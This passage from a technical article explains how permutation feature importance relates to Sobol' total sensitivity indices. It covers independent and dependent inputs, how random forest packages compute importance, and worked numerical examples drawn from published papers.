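The random functions had no known formula for their indices, so Puy and colleagues calculated the "true" values with Jansen's estimator on larger samples. This could have favoured that estimator in the comparison, but the effect was probably small, because an estimator by Janon, Monod and their co-authors, which uses a different formula, matched those values at least as well. The best estimators were less accurate when the input distributions were strongly skewed. All the tests used independent inputs and functions that the analyst could evaluate at any chosen input. Estimating T_j from a fixed set of data with dependent inputs is harder and needs other methods.

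### The loss from removing an input

T_j also measures what a predictor loses when it has to do without input j. Under squared loss, the best predictor that uses only the other inputs is E[Y | X_-j]. This is the same as E[m(X) | X_-j], since the noise averages to zero at every x. Recall that the expected loss of any predictor is the noise term plus its mean squared distance from m. For m itself that distance is zero. The removal loss, which is the rise in expected loss when the best predictor must do without X_j, is therefore

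E[(m(X) − E[m(X) | X_-j])²] = E[Var(m(X) | X_-j)] = T_j

Without the fertiliser records, the best forecast of the harvest has an expected loss of 5 + 1 = 6, where the 1 comes from noise. A forecast from m has an expected loss of 1, so the difference is 5.

*An approximation theoretic perspective of the Sobol' indices with dependent variables* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018) proves the equivalent statement for simulators, that the total index share is the squared error of the best approximation to the function without using the input, divided by the function's variance. *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (Huang and Joseph, 2024) expresses this share as the fall in R², the proportion of variance that a predictor explains.

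Because this is the best approximation that doesn't use X_j, no other such approximation can have a mean squared error below T_j. Engineers often simplify a simulator by fixing an unimportant input at a constant, and Hart and Gremaud show that the resulting mean squared error can't be smaller than T_j. It can be larger. If we fix X_1 at c in m = X_1 + X_2 + X_1X_2, the error is (X_1 − c)(1 + X_2), with a mean square of 2(1 + c²). Fixing X_1 at its mean of 0 gives T_1 = 2, but fixing it at 1 gives 4.

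### What survives when the inputs are dependent

The variance decomposition requires independent inputs, although the argument about removal did not, and Hart and Gremaud use a simple example to show how it fails without them. Let m = X_1 + X_2, where both inputs are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5. Knowing X_1 tells us something about X_2, so the average of m given X_1 is 1.5X_1. The main effects are therefore 1.5X_1 and 1.5X_2. They add up to 1.5m, so the "interaction" has to be −0.5(X_1 + X_2), even though the function is a plain sum.

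The variances of these pieces are 2.25, 2.25 and 0.75, which add up to 5.25, but Var(m) is only 3. The covariances of the pieces with m do add up to Var(m). Divided by Var(m), they give shares of 0.75, 0.75 and −0.5, but a contribution of −50% to a variance is hard to interpret. The first-order share of X_1, 0.75, is also larger than its total share, 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25.

That last number still has a clear meaning. Someone who knows X_2 will guess 0.5X_2 for X_1, and the variance of the error is 0.75. So T_1 = 0.75, a quarter of Var(m), and this is exactly what the best predictor loses without X_1. (The marginal total index, which treats X_1 as if it were independent of X_2, would be 1.)

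*Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (2023) proves that a decomposition exists for dependent inputs under two conditions weaker than independence. The first rules out cases where some inputs exactly determine others. The terms may still be correlated, in which case their variances need not sum to the total variance. Reading T_j as the removal loss is therefore safer when inputs are dependent.

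Removing X_1 or X_2 alone raises the loss by 0.75, but removing both raises it by 3, twice the sum of the separate increases. This happens because each input can partly substitute for the other when only one is removed. With independent inputs, the increase in loss from removing a group never exceeds the sum of the separate total indices, so an analyst can safely drop several inputs whose indices are all tiny. Dropping them together could be a serious mistake if the inputs are dependent.

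T_j also depends on which other inputs are included. Huang and Joseph take m = X_1 + X_2 and add an input X_3 that does not affect m but has a correlation of 0.9 with X_2. The total index share of X_2 falls from 0.5 to 0.095, because X_3 is a good substitute for it. Huang and Joseph recommend removing irrelevant inputs like X_3 before measuring importance. This makes sense for someone who wants to know what m depends on. Someone deciding whether to keep paying for measurements of X_2, with X_3 already in the database, needs the share computed with X_3 included, which is 0.095.

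### Noise and the total index

Many texts write the total index with Y in place of m(X), as E[Var(Y | X_-j)]. For a deterministic simulator the two are identical. With noisy data they are not. By the law of total variance, the variance of Y for someone who knows X_-j is the variance of m plus the average variance of the noise, so

E[Var(Y | X_-j)] = T_j + E[Var(Y | X)]

The last term is the noise variance, averaged over the inputs if it differs between them. In the harvest example it is 1, so the formula with Y gives 6 for fertiliser and 11 for irrigation instead of 5 and 10. These are the expected losses of the best predictors without each input, not the increases in loss. Every score rises by the same amount, so the order of the inputs stays the same, but an input with no effect gets a score equal to the noise variance instead of zero.

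*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, by Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, defines the total index as E[Var(Y | X_-j)] and states a theorem that it equals six other expressions, including the removal loss. The six expressions all equal T_j, with or without noise, but the definition equals them only if there is no noise. The proof in the appendix shows that the removal loss is the mean squared difference between m(X) and E[m(X) | X_-j], and that an expression based on a conditional copy equals E[Var(m(X) | X_-j)]. No step connects either result to the variance of Y. Replacing Y with m(X) in the definition makes the theorem correct.

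Huang and Joseph estimate the noise variance by comparing the outcomes of cases that nearly match on every input, then subtract it. In a simulation with 10,000 noisy observations, an estimator without this correction consistently overestimated the total indices, while theirs was accurate.

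## Why permutation importance is twice the total index for independent inputs

Permutation importance and the total index both depend on how far the predictions move when an analyst redraws one input. The squared-loss expansion shows that the importance of an input for m is the mean squared movement, and Jansen's formula shows that the total index is half of it. Together they give a theorem. Suppose the loss is squared error, the model is the regression function (f = m), and X_j is independent of the other inputs. Then

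PI_j(m) = 2T_j

The proof takes two lines:

PI_j(m) = E[(m(X) − m(X_j', X_-j))²]

= 2E[Var(m(X) | X_-j)] = 2T_j

The first line expands the squared loss, and the cross term vanishes because f = m. The second line is Jansen's formula, which requires a copy of X_j drawn from its conditional distribution given the other inputs. Permutation supplies an independent copy, which has the same distribution as the conditional copy only if X_j is independent of the other inputs. The theorem doesn't require those other inputs to be independent of one another, so it can hold for one column of a data set and fail for another.

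In the harvest example, the importance of fertiliser for m was 10 and its total index was 5. For irrigation, a wrong entry changes the prediction by 4 tonnes without fertiliser and by 8 tonnes with it. The squares of these changes average 40, and half of the scrambled entries are wrong, so irrigation's importance is 20, twice its total index of 10.

For m = X_1 + X_2 + X_1X_2, the expected squared change from redrawing X_1 was 4, so PI_1(m) = 4, again twice the total index of 2.

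### Noise does no harm

Since noise does not change PI_j(m), the theorem holds even when m predicts poorly. If the noise in the harvest had a variance of 100 instead of 1, m would explain only 14/114, or 12%, of the harvest's variance, but the importance of fertiliser would still be 10.

With the original noise, the additive harvest model explains 87% of the variance, but its importance for fertiliser was 8. The theorem requires f to be close to m, which a high R² doesn't guarantee.

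The theorem therefore does not require the "perfect predictor" in Borgonovo and colleagues' version. Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, likewise assume a model that reproduces every outcome exactly. Bénard and colleagues allow noise but require it to be independent of the inputs. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2014), in *Grouped variable importance with random forests*, assume only that the noise has mean zero and finite variance at every x.

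### Why shuffling costs twice as much as removing

T_j is also the increase in loss from removing input j, so by the theorem, shuffling the input raises the loss twice as much as removing it. The increase is larger because the model with a shuffled column predicts from a randomly drawn value of the input, whereas without the input one can predict the average output over its possible values.

Irrigated plots are expected to yield 12 tonnes with fertiliser and 6 without. Someone without fertiliser records predicts 9, misses by 3 either way, and has a squared error of 9 (leaving noise aside). A model with a scrambled fertiliser entry predicts 6 or 12 at random. It is right half the time and off by 6 tonnes otherwise, so its mean squared error is 36/2 = 18.

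For the general case, write A for the average prediction when X_j is unknown, E[m(X) | X_-j]. The movement of the prediction is then a difference of two deviations from A:

m(X) − m(X_j', X_-j) = (m(X) − A) − (m(X_j', X_-j) − A)

The first deviation is the error from removing the input. The second arises because the random replacement gives an output above or below the average. Given the other inputs, the two deviations are independent and have mean zero, and each has an overall mean square of T_j. The second T_j is entirely the extra error from using a random value instead of the average.

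An analyst can reduce this cost by drawing K replacement values for each case, averaging the K predictions, and only then computing the loss. An average of K independent draws has 1/K of the variance of a single draw, so the increase in loss becomes

(1 + 1/K) T_j

One draw gives 2T_j, averaging the predictions from two draws gives 1.5T_j, and averaging ten gives 1.1T_j. On the irrigated plots, the average of two random predictions is 6 a quarter of the time, 9 half of the time and 12 a quarter of the time. Its mean squared error is 13.5, which is 1.5T_j with T_j = 9.

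Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) prove this formula for conditional copies in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*. They divide the score by 1 + 1/K to recover the total index from any number of draws K, so a score from a single draw is halved. They say their result corrects a 2021 theorem by Hooker and co-authors, who had claimed that dropping an input and redrawing it conditionally give the same importance. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, the same three researchers point out that the usual taxonomies would put the rescaled score and the removal loss in different categories, even though both equal the total index.

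Averaging the increases in loss over ten shuffles of a column still gives 2T_j in expectation, because each loss includes the variance that the shuffled values add to the predictions. Repeated shuffles make the estimate more stable, but removing the extra T_j requires averaging the predictions across shuffles before computing the loss.

### What random forest software computes

Random forest packages average different quantities, so two of them can report scores for the same data that differ by a factor of two. Bénard and colleagues inspected the code of four packages, scikit-learn for Python and three for R, each with about half a million users in 2020. They found three versions of Breiman's measure and proved what each converges to as the data set grows. The table gives the limits for independent inputs.

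| Version | Shuffling | Scoring | Packages | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train-test | One shuffle of separate test data | Loss of the whole forest | scikit-learn, randomForestSRC | 2T_j |
| Breiman-Cutler | A new shuffle for each tree, among the cases left out of its sample | Loss of each tree, then averaged | ranger, randomForestSRC, randomForest (rescaled) | 2T_j |
| Ishwaran-Kogalur | A new shuffle for each tree, among the cases left out of its sample | Predictions averaged over trees, then the loss | randomForestSRC | T_j |

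The K-draw formula explains these limits. In the train-test version, every tree receives the same replacement value for a given case, so averaging the trees does not average over different replacements. The Breiman-Cutler version uses many replacements but computes a loss for each tree before averaging. Both are equivalent to K = 1. In the Ishwaran-Kogalur version, each tree that left out a given case predicts with a different replacement value, and the program averages these predictions before it computes the loss, so K is the number of such trees. In a forest of 500 trees that each leave out about 37% of the cases, K is about 184, and by the formula the score is only half a percent above T_j.

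Earlier proofs covered simplified versions of the procedure or assumed a property of forests known only for trees built without looking at the data. Bénard and colleagues analyse forests much closer to the ones people use, but they still assume, among other things, that m is continuous, that the inputs fill a box without gaps, and that the trees can learn m in the limit. The limit of the Ishwaran-Kogalur version also requires the number of trees to grow with the data.

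With independent inputs, all three versions rank the inputs in the same order once there is enough data. With dependent inputs, they can differ by more than a constant factor. Bénard and colleagues expect the Ishwaran-Kogalur version to be the most efficient when inputs are independent, because the train-test version sets aside part of the data for testing and the Breiman-Cutler version relies on single trees, which predict less accurately than the forest.

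The randomForest package divides the Breiman-Cutler score by the standard deviation of the differences in error, so its output no longer estimates 2T_j. Bénard and colleagues call this division questionable because the standard deviation is near zero for an irrelevant input, which could therefore get a high score.

The default importance method in randomForestSRC is "anti", which sends a case the wrong way at every split on the input instead of permuting the input. The manual page, randomForestSRC's *VIMP for Single or Grouped Variables*, lists "anti" ahead of "permute", and *Tree-Based Machine Learning Methods for Prediction, Variable Selection and Causal Inference*, a tutorial that covers the package, confirms that users get "anti" if they request importance without choosing a type. If the trees reproduced m, this method would give every harvest case the wrong fertiliser entry and raise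 the loss by 20, which is four times the total index.

The function works in blocks of ten trees by default, according to the manual page. A block of one tree would give the Breiman-Cutler score, and a single block of the whole forest would give the Ishwaran-Kogalur score. In a block of ten, usually only three or four trees leave out a given case, so by the K-draw formula a permutation score should be about 1.3 times T_j.

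### A drop in R² of more than one

Analysts often report permutation importance as a drop in R². Since R² is 1 minus the ratio of expected loss to Var(Y), the drop is PI_j / Var(Y). When the theorem holds, this is twice the total index share, which can be as large as 1, so the drop can be as large as 2.

With the original noise, m has an R² of 14/15, or 0.93. Scrambling the irrigation entries lowers it by 20/15, or 1.33, to −0.40. A negative R² means the predictions are worse than always guessing the overall mean. The best forecast without irrigation has an R² of 0.27, a drop of 0.67. Halving the drop of 1.33 therefore gives the share of the variance that depends on irrigation.

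The theorem also sets a ceiling. T_j cannot exceed the variance of m, which in turn cannot exceed the variance of Y, so

PI_j(m) = 2T_j ≤ 2Var(m) ≤ 2Var(Y)

If the importance exceeds 2Var(Y) by more than sampling error can explain, at least one of the conditions has failed. For example, let Y = X_1 − X_2, where both inputs have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The variance of Y is 0.2, but the importance of X_1 for m is 2, ten times as large. The importance can also exceed 2Var(Y) if the model overestimates an input's effect. If Y = X_1 with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model predicts 3X_1, its ordinary loss is 4 and its loss after scrambling is 10, so the importance is 6, or 6Var(Y).

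A stricter test uses the model's own accuracy. If f = m, the loss before shuffling is all noise and Var(m) equals R² times Var(Y), so shuffling a column can lower R² by at most twice its original value. If a model has an R² of 0.3 and shuffling one column lowers it by 0.8, the conditions cannot all hold. Passing the test is only weak evidence that they do, because the additive harvest model passes easily and still gives the wrong importance for fertiliser.

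The theorem extends to groups of inputs. Gregorutti and colleagues apply the same permutation to every column in a group, which keeps the group's values together. If the group is independent of the remaining inputs, its importance for m is twice the variance that remains when only the group is unknown. Shuffling both harvest treatments together leaves no input known, so the importance reaches the ceiling of 2 × 14 = 28. The separate importances add up to 30 rather than 28 because the interaction counts towards both. For an additive function of independent inputs, a group's importance equals the sum of its members' importances.

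### Who found the link

The factor of two came out of research on flight safety. Gregorutti, who worked for Safety Line, wanted to know which flight-recorder measurements predict long landings. Gregorutti and colleagues posted their first preprint on correlated inputs and permutation importance in November 2013. A proposition in their later work on groups covers any m that is the sum of a function of the group and a function of the other inputs. For such an m, the group's importance is twice the variance of the group's function. With independent inputs, that variance is the group's total index, though Gregorutti and colleagues don't state the proposition in terms of sensitivity analysis.

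Gregorutti linked permutation importance to total indices in 2015. *A comprehensive comparison of two variable importance analysis techniques in high dimensions* (2015), published that August in an environmental modelling journal, also derives the result that permutation importance converges to twice the unnormalised total index. Because the two results appeared so close together, it seems fairer to credit both.

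The engineering article uses this result to argue that permutation importance is a good way to screen out inputs that don't matter, since a total index includes interactions. It compares the measure with Morris' screening design, which changes one input at a time from randomly chosen starting points. Permutation importance was much more efficient for models with many inputs and few interactions. Its performance got worse when interactions dominated, but it remained competitive.

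Song, He and colleagues (2021), in *Variable Importance Measure System Based on Advanced Random Forest*, used the link in the opposite direction, to estimate sensitivity indices from a forest when simulations take a lot of computation. In one example, they ran a structural simulation of the mast that holds a space station's solar panels 210 times, fitted a forest to the results and ranked the inputs by its importance scores. The ranking depends on how well the forest approximates the simulator, which is the condition f = m again.

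Bénard and colleagues' main contribution was to connect the theorem to the algorithms in real software. Borgonovo and colleagues stated the theorem for both kinds of replacement. In their version, permutation importance for a perfect predictor is twice the ordinary total index if the replacement is a conditional copy, and twice the marginal total index if it is an independent copy. The two indices are equal when the inputs are independent.

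By Bénard and colleagues' definition and corollary, the unnormalised total index is the amount of explained variance lost when an input is removed, and permutation importance is twice that amount. The factor of two is easy to misplace, and even their own account of Gregorutti's result describes the total index as "twice the amount of explained variance lost".

### Designs that make the inputs independent

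The inputs are independent in a full factorial design because it includes every combination of their possible values equally often. Knowing one input therefore gives no information about the others.

Rewolinski and colleagues study tables of this kind in which the inputs are a data analyst's choices. In a multiverse analysis, researchers repeat a study under every reasonable combination of choices, such as which outliers to exclude or which statistical model to fit, and see how the conclusion changes. One such analysis tested whether people take fewer precautions against hurricanes with feminine names. It had seven decisions with two to six options each, for a total of 1,728 combinations.

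Each combination has a fixed result, so there is no noise, and a model that reproduces the whole table equals m. Shuffling a column of a complete table never creates a combination that is missing from it. Rewolinski and colleagues prove that the expected permutation importance of a model equal to m is twice the total index. Because the rows here are the entire population rather than a sample, permutations that leave a row in place cause no bias, and the average over all permutations is exactly 2T_j.

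They also use an artificial example with three yes-or-no decisions to show what happens when the model doesn't reproduce the table. Changing either of the first two decisions always shifts the result by 5 percentage points, but the direction depends on the other one. Changing the third shifts the result by 4 points in a consistent direction. The total indices are 0.000625 for each of the first two decisions and 0.0004 for the third, so the permutation importances should be twice as large, at 0.00125, 0.00125 and 0.0008.

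A random forest with scikit-learn's default settings gave 0.00054, 0.00053 and 0.00073, averaged over ten runs, which ranked the third decision first. Each tree had missed some of the eight combinations, and its predictions for those were closer to the overall average, which hid much of the interaction. When every tree was trained on the full table and could consider every decision at each split, the forest reproduced the results and ranked the decisions correctly. But an analyst with a complete table can calculate the total indices directly, as Rewolinski and colleagues recommend, without a model.

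Even designed tables can be missing some combinations. Another of their examples, a study of fertility and voting, has 270 combinations of choices, but researchers could run only 210 of them because one way of estimating a woman's cycle rules out some of the criteria for excluding participants. The decisions in that table are therefore not independent, and shuffling a column can produce an analysis that nobody could run.

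## What changes when inputs depend on one another

Suppose the farmer now fertilises 80% of the irrigated plots and only 20% of the dry ones. Half of all plots still get fertiliser, half still get water, and the expected harvest for each combination stays the same. An independent copy of the fertiliser entry is still wrong half of the time on both kinds of plot, so the importance of fertiliser for m is still 10. But its total index falls from 5 to 3.2, because fertiliser is now much easier to predict from irrigation. The variance that remains once irrigation is known is 36 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 5.76 on irrigated plots and 4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.64 on dry ones, which average to 3.2. The importance therefore exceeds twice the total index, 6.4, by 3.6.

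### Where the rest of the increase comes from

With squared loss and f = m, PI_j(m) is still the mean squared movement of the prediction. The difference is that, once the other inputs are known, a case's own value of X_j and the independent copy no longer have the same distribution. We therefore need two averages of m:

A = E[m(X) | X_-j]

B = E[m(X_j', X_-j) | X_-j]

A is the average of m over the values of X_j that occur alongside these particular other inputs, and B is the average of m over the values that X_j takes in the whole population. On irrigated plots, m is 6 without fertiliser and 12 with it. A is 10.8 for these plots because 80% of them get fertiliser, and B is 9 because half of all plots do.

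The movement of the prediction now has an extra term in the middle:

m(X) − m(X_j', X_-j) = (m(X) − A) + (A − B) − (m(X_j', X_-j) − B)

Hold X_-j fixed. The first and last brackets are then independent and have mean zero, and A − B is a constant, so every cross term vanishes when we square and average. What remains is

PI_j(m) = T_j + M_j + D_j

T_j is the total index, as before. M_j = E[Var(m(X_j', X_-j) | X_-j)] is the marginal total index, the total index computed as if X_j were independent of X_-j, with each keeping its own distribution. D_j = E[(A − B)²] is the mean squared change in the average of m caused by permuting. If X_j is independent of the other inputs, then A = B, D_j is zero, M_j equals T_j, and the factor of two applies again.

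Bénard and colleagues derived this decomposition for the limits of the random forest scores. For fertiliser it works out as follows.

| Plots | A | B | Part of T | Part of M | Part of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 2.4 | 3 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Irrigated | 10.8 | 9 | 5.76 | 9 | 3.24 |
| Average | | | 3.2 | 5 | 1.8 |

The averages add up to 10.

Bénard and colleagues write that D_j "seems to have no clear interpretation", but I think it is the increase in expected loss from ignoring the information the other inputs contain about X_j. We can see this by comparing three forecasters who have all lost the fertiliser records. The first uses irrigation as a hint and forecasts A, with an expected loss T_j higher than that of m. The second ignores the hint and forecasts B, which raises the expected loss by a further D_j. The third forecasts from a fertiliser entry picked at random from the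 whole population, which adds another M_j.

This also explains the Ishwaran-Kogalur score, which averages predictions over many shuffles before computing the loss. With K independent draws per case, the increase in loss is

T_j + D_j + M_j / K

More draws remove M_j but do not change D_j, because the average prediction approaches B, not A. Bénard and colleagues therefore find that the score converges to T_j + D_j. For fertiliser this limit is 5, whereas removing the input raises the expected loss by only 3.2. With dependent inputs, this version overstates the total index whenever D_j is positive.

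None of the three parts can be negative, so PI_j(m) is never less than T_j. Bénard and colleagues show that M_j is zero exactly when T_j is zero, under conditions where every combination of input values in a box can occur. If T_j is zero, m doesn't change with X_j, so D_j is zero too. Under these conditions, which rule out perfect dependence, PI_j(m) and T_j are therefore zero for the same inputs, though they can differ in size and rank the inputs differently.

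### Linear functions and a reversed ranking

Take a linear m in which X_1 has coefficient b. All inputs are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and X_1 has correlation r with X_2 and is independent of the rest. The best guess for X_1 from the other inputs is rX_2, which leaves a variance of 1 − r². So

T_1 = b²(1 − r²), M_1 = b², D_1 = b²r²

As the correlation r grows, D_1 increases by exactly as much as T_1 decreases, and PI_1 stays at 2b². At r = 0.9, PI_1 is more than ten times T_1.

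Dependence between inputs can reverse an importance ranking. Let Y = X_1 + X_2 + 0.7X_3 + noise, where X_1 and X_2 have a correlation of 0.9 and X_3 is independent of both.

| Input | T | M | D | PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X_1 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.81 | 2 |
| X_2 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.81 | 2 |
| X_3 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.98 |

An analyst might save money by no longer measuring the input with the lowest permutation importance. That input is X_3, and dropping it raises the expected loss by 0.49, whereas dropping X_1 would raise it by 0.19. The Ishwaran-Kogalur score would lead to the same mistake, since its limits are 1, 1 and 0.49 for X_1, X_2 and X_3.

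Removing an input also changes the scores. Without X_1, the best predictor becomes 1.9X_2 + 0.7X_3, because X_2 now also serves as a proxy for X_1. The importance of X_2 rises from 2 to 2 × 1.9² = 7.22, and its total index from 0.19 to 3.61. The theorem holds again because the two remaining inputs are independent.

Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025) compare shuffling with removal for linear regression in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*. They find that shuffling tracks an input's coefficient, while removal tracks its t-statistic, which is the coefficient divided by its standard error. In the notation used here, with n cases and coefficients at their true values, their result is t² = (n − 1)T_j / Var(noise). The two measures can therefore disagree when an input has a large coefficient but a small t-statistic.

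Bladen and colleagues build correlated inputs by mixing independent normal variables. Each input is its own variable plus Δ times each of the others. Raising Δ raises the correlations but also the variances, so permutation importance goes up. With three inputs and Δ = 0.5, the correlations are 0.83 and each input has a variance of 1.5. The importance of an input with coefficient b is then 3b², up from 2b² at Δ = 0, while its total index falls from b² to 0.36b². The rise in importance comes entirely from the larger variance. Standardising the inputs, which they mention as a remedy, would remove this rise if b stayed the same.

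The proposed formula for removal relies on a conjecture about how much the remaining coefficients grow to compensate for the missing one. The conjecture is correct. Each remaining input's coefficient grows by b times that input's coefficient in the best linear prediction of the missing input, and this prediction coefficient has exactly the conjectured form. The removal measure is therefore the square root of T_j.

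Fitted forests follow these formulas less closely because f differs from m. Bladen and colleagues explain that trees tend to split early on correlated inputs that push the prediction in the same direction, which inflates the importance of those inputs.

### Any additive function

The linear result extends to any additive function, m(X) = g_1(X_1) + ... + g_p(X_p). Replacing X_j moves the prediction by g_j(X_j) − g_j(X_j'), whatever the other inputs are, so

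PI_j(m) = 2Var(g_j(X_j)) = 2M_j

Gregorutti and colleagues proved the first equality, and Bénard and colleagues proved the link to M_j. The total index T_j is E[Var(g_j(X_j) | X_-j)], and D_j is Var(E[g_j(X_j) | X_-j]). By the law of total variance, these add up to Var(g_j(X_j)), so T_j + D_j = M_j. For an additive function, permutation importance therefore equals twice the total index plus 2D_j, and is never below twice the total index because D_j is a variance.

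Independence is sufficient for the theorem but not necessary, because the excess can be zero even when the inputs are dependent. The excess is zero whenever the mean of g_j(X_j) given the other inputs doesn't depend on their values. Suppose m = X_1 + X_2, and X_1 is symmetric around zero for every value of X_2 but more spread out when X_2 is large. The mean of X_1 is then zero whatever the value of X_2, so D_1 is zero and PI_1 = 2T_1.

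At the other extreme, perfect dependence leaves permutation importance undefined. In Cho and Joseph's example, Y = X_1 + X_2 and the inputs are perfectly correlated. If X_1 always equals X_2, the functions X_1 + X_2 and 2X_2 make identical predictions for every input that can occur, so either can serve as m. Shuffling X_1 raises the loss by 2 under the first function and by nothing under the second. As Cho and Joseph note, the joint distribution does not determine which inputs belong in the formula. The total index of X_1 is zero either way, because it depends only on the values of m at combinations that occur.

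### Why the importance of correlated inputs can shrink

Gregorutti and colleagues conclude that permutation importance is "strongly sensitive" to correlation between inputs, whereas in the linear result the importance was 2b² at every correlation. Both are right, because the two analyses hold different quantities fixed as the correlation changes.

In their simplest case, two inputs with variance 1 have correlation c with each other, and each has correlation τ with an outcome that also has variance 1. All the variables are normal, so m is linear. Part of X_1's correlation with the outcome comes through X_2, which gives τ = b(1 + c). If τ stays the same while c rises, b has to fall:

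PI_1 = 2b² = 2τ² / (1 + c)²

With τ = 0.7, the importance is 0.98 when the inputs are uncorrelated and 0.27 when their correlation is 0.9.

The importance falls only because b is 0.37 instead of 0.7. Shuffling X_1 leaves the coefficients of m unchanged, and X_2 does nothing to correct a wrong value of X_1. Gregorutti and colleagues instead explain the fall by saying that permuting one input does not raise the error much, because the other carries similar information. That explanation fits the case where an analyst removes an input and refits, but not shuffling. The total index falls much further, from 0.49 to 0.026, because both the smaller coefficient and the overlap between the inputs reduce it.

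Which comparison is more useful depends on what produced the data. If a physical law fixes the effect of each input, the coefficients and the importance do not change as the inputs become more correlated. Choosing among many blood tests that each predict a disease about equally well is closer to the situation Gregorutti and colleagues describe.

The effect gets stronger in larger groups. With p inputs that all have correlation c with one another, the coefficient is τ/(1 − c + pc). For τ = 0.7 and c = 0.5, the importance of each input is 0.44 in a group of two, 0.03 in a group of ten and 0.001 in a group of 62. Discarding every input with importance below 0.01 would remove all 62, although together they explain 96% of the variance of the outcome.

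Negative correlation raises the importance. With τ = 0.3 and c = −0.8, b is 1.5 and the importance is 4.5, compared with 0.18 for uncorrelated inputs. The two inputs mostly cancel each other out, so each needs a larger coefficient to have the same correlation with the outcome. When the coefficients stay fixed, the sign of the correlation doesn't affect either measure, because the correlation enters only as r².

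Gregorutti and colleagues advise analysts who discard inputs one at a time to recompute the importances after each step. In their illustration, two inputs have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and a covariance of 0.7 with the outcome. Four independent inputs have a covariance of 0.6 with it, and six more are irrelevant. (They call these covariances correlations, but the outcome has a variance of 2.) By the formula, the correlated inputs start with an importance of 0.27 each and the independent ones with 0.72. An analyst who kept this ranking would discard both correlated inputs before any of the independent ones. But once one of the pair is discarded, the recomputed importance of the other is 0.98, the highest of any input. In their simulation, this input ranked first when the importances were recomputed and fifth when they were not.

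### When inputs interact

For an additive function, permutation importance depends only on each input's own distribution and effect. Interactions change this, and D_j can become the largest part. Bénard and colleagues give an example with five normal inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The sign of X_3 works as a switch:

m = 1.5X_1X_2 if X_3 > 0, and m = X_4X_5 if X_3 < 0

X_1 and X_2 have a correlation of 0.9, X_4 and X_5 have a correlation of 0.6, and there are no other correlations. Their formulas give these values:

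| Input | T | M | D | PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X_1 and X_2, each | 0.21 | 1.13 | 2.73 | 4.07 |
| X_3 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 | 3.00 |
| X_4 and X_5, each | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 1.36 |

The inputs with the highest permutation importance, X_1 and X_2, have the lowest total indices. Two-thirds of their importance is D_j.

A case with X_2 = 2 and X_3 > 0 shows why D_j is so large. Someone who doesn't know X_1 but knows about the correlation guesses 1.8 for it, so they forecast 1.5 × 1.8 × 2 = 5.4. Someone who ignores the correlation forecasts 0, because X_1 averages zero in the population. If the model added X_1 and X_2 instead of multiplying them, ignoring the correlation of 0.9 would shift the forecast by only 1.8 times the coefficient of X_1. The product also multiplies this shift by X_2, so the squared difference between the two forecasts grows with the fourth power of X_2.

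In general, if the first product has coefficient a and correlation ρ, then for X_1

T_1 = a²(1 − ρ²)/2 and PI_1 = a²(1 + ρ²)

Stronger correlation lowers the total index and raises the permutation importance. Suppose the two products have the same coefficient and differ only in how correlated their inputs are. To drop one of these four inputs with the smallest increase in loss, an analyst should choose from the more correlated pair, where the remaining input is a better substitute. Permutation importance is always lower for the less correlated pair, so an analyst who relied on it would drop an input from that pair instead.

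The claim that permutation importance ignores correlation is therefore true of additive functions with fixed effects, but not of functions in general.

### Shuffling can also understate

When inputs are dependent, PI_j can fall below 2T_j if the function has interactions, although it hasn't in the examples so far. For additive functions, Bénard and colleagues show that M_j is at least T_j, so PI_j is at least 2T_j. They remark that the bound on M_j "may also hold in the general case with interactions", but a small example shows that it doesn't.

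Let m = X_1X_2, where X_2 is 0 or 1 with equal probability. X_1 is nonzero with probability 0.8 when X_2 = 1 and 0.2 when X_2 = 0. A nonzero X_1 is equally likely to be +1 or −1.

If X_2 = 1, then m = X_1, which has a variance of 0.8. If X_2 = 0, then m is zero and has no variance. The total index is the average of these two variances, so T_1 = 0.4.

For M_1, X_1 follows its overall distribution, in which it is nonzero half of the time and has variance 0.5. X_1 still affects m only when X_2 = 1, so M_1 = 0.25. Since X_1 has mean zero for every value of X_2, D_1 = 0. The permutation importance is therefore 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65, well below 2T_1 = 0.8.

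This happens because X_1 varies most in the cases where m responds to it. Shuffling gives many of those cases a zero from a case with X_2 = 0, so the replacement values vary less than the originals. Something similar could happen in medicine if doctors often adjusted a drug's dose for patients who are sensitive to it and rarely for anyone else. Shuffling would give many sensitive patients the standard dose, and the model's predictions for them would change less than if the replacement doses had come from other sensitive patients.

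The proof for additive functions has no counterpart here, because the variance of X_1's effect depends on X_2. For m = X_1X_2, with X_1 symmetric around zero at every value of X_2, the difference has a simple form:

T_1 − M_1 = Cov(X_1², X_2²)

In the example this is 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15. If X_1 tended to be large when X_2 was small, the covariance would be negative and shuffling would again overstate importance.

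M_1 can also be smaller than T_1 under the conditions that Bénard and colleagues impose. They assume continuous inputs that can take every combination of values in a box, whereas the inputs in the example take only a few values. But we can spread each value over a narrow range, keep X_1 symmetric, and add a small probability of every other combination. The covariance then changes only slightly, so M_1 stays below T_1.

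Since PI_j is never less than T_j, shuffling can understate 2T_j by at most half, but it can come close to that. If X_2 = 1 in a tenth of cases, and X_1 is nonzero in 90% of those cases but in 1% of the others, then T_1 is 0.09 and PI_1 is 0.0999, whereas the theorem would give a PI_1 of 0.18.

PI_j(m) alone gives an upper bound on the total index, because T_j ≤ PI_j(m). Half of PI_j(m) is guaranteed to be an upper bound only when m is additive or X_j is independent of the other inputs.

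### Decorrelated LOCO

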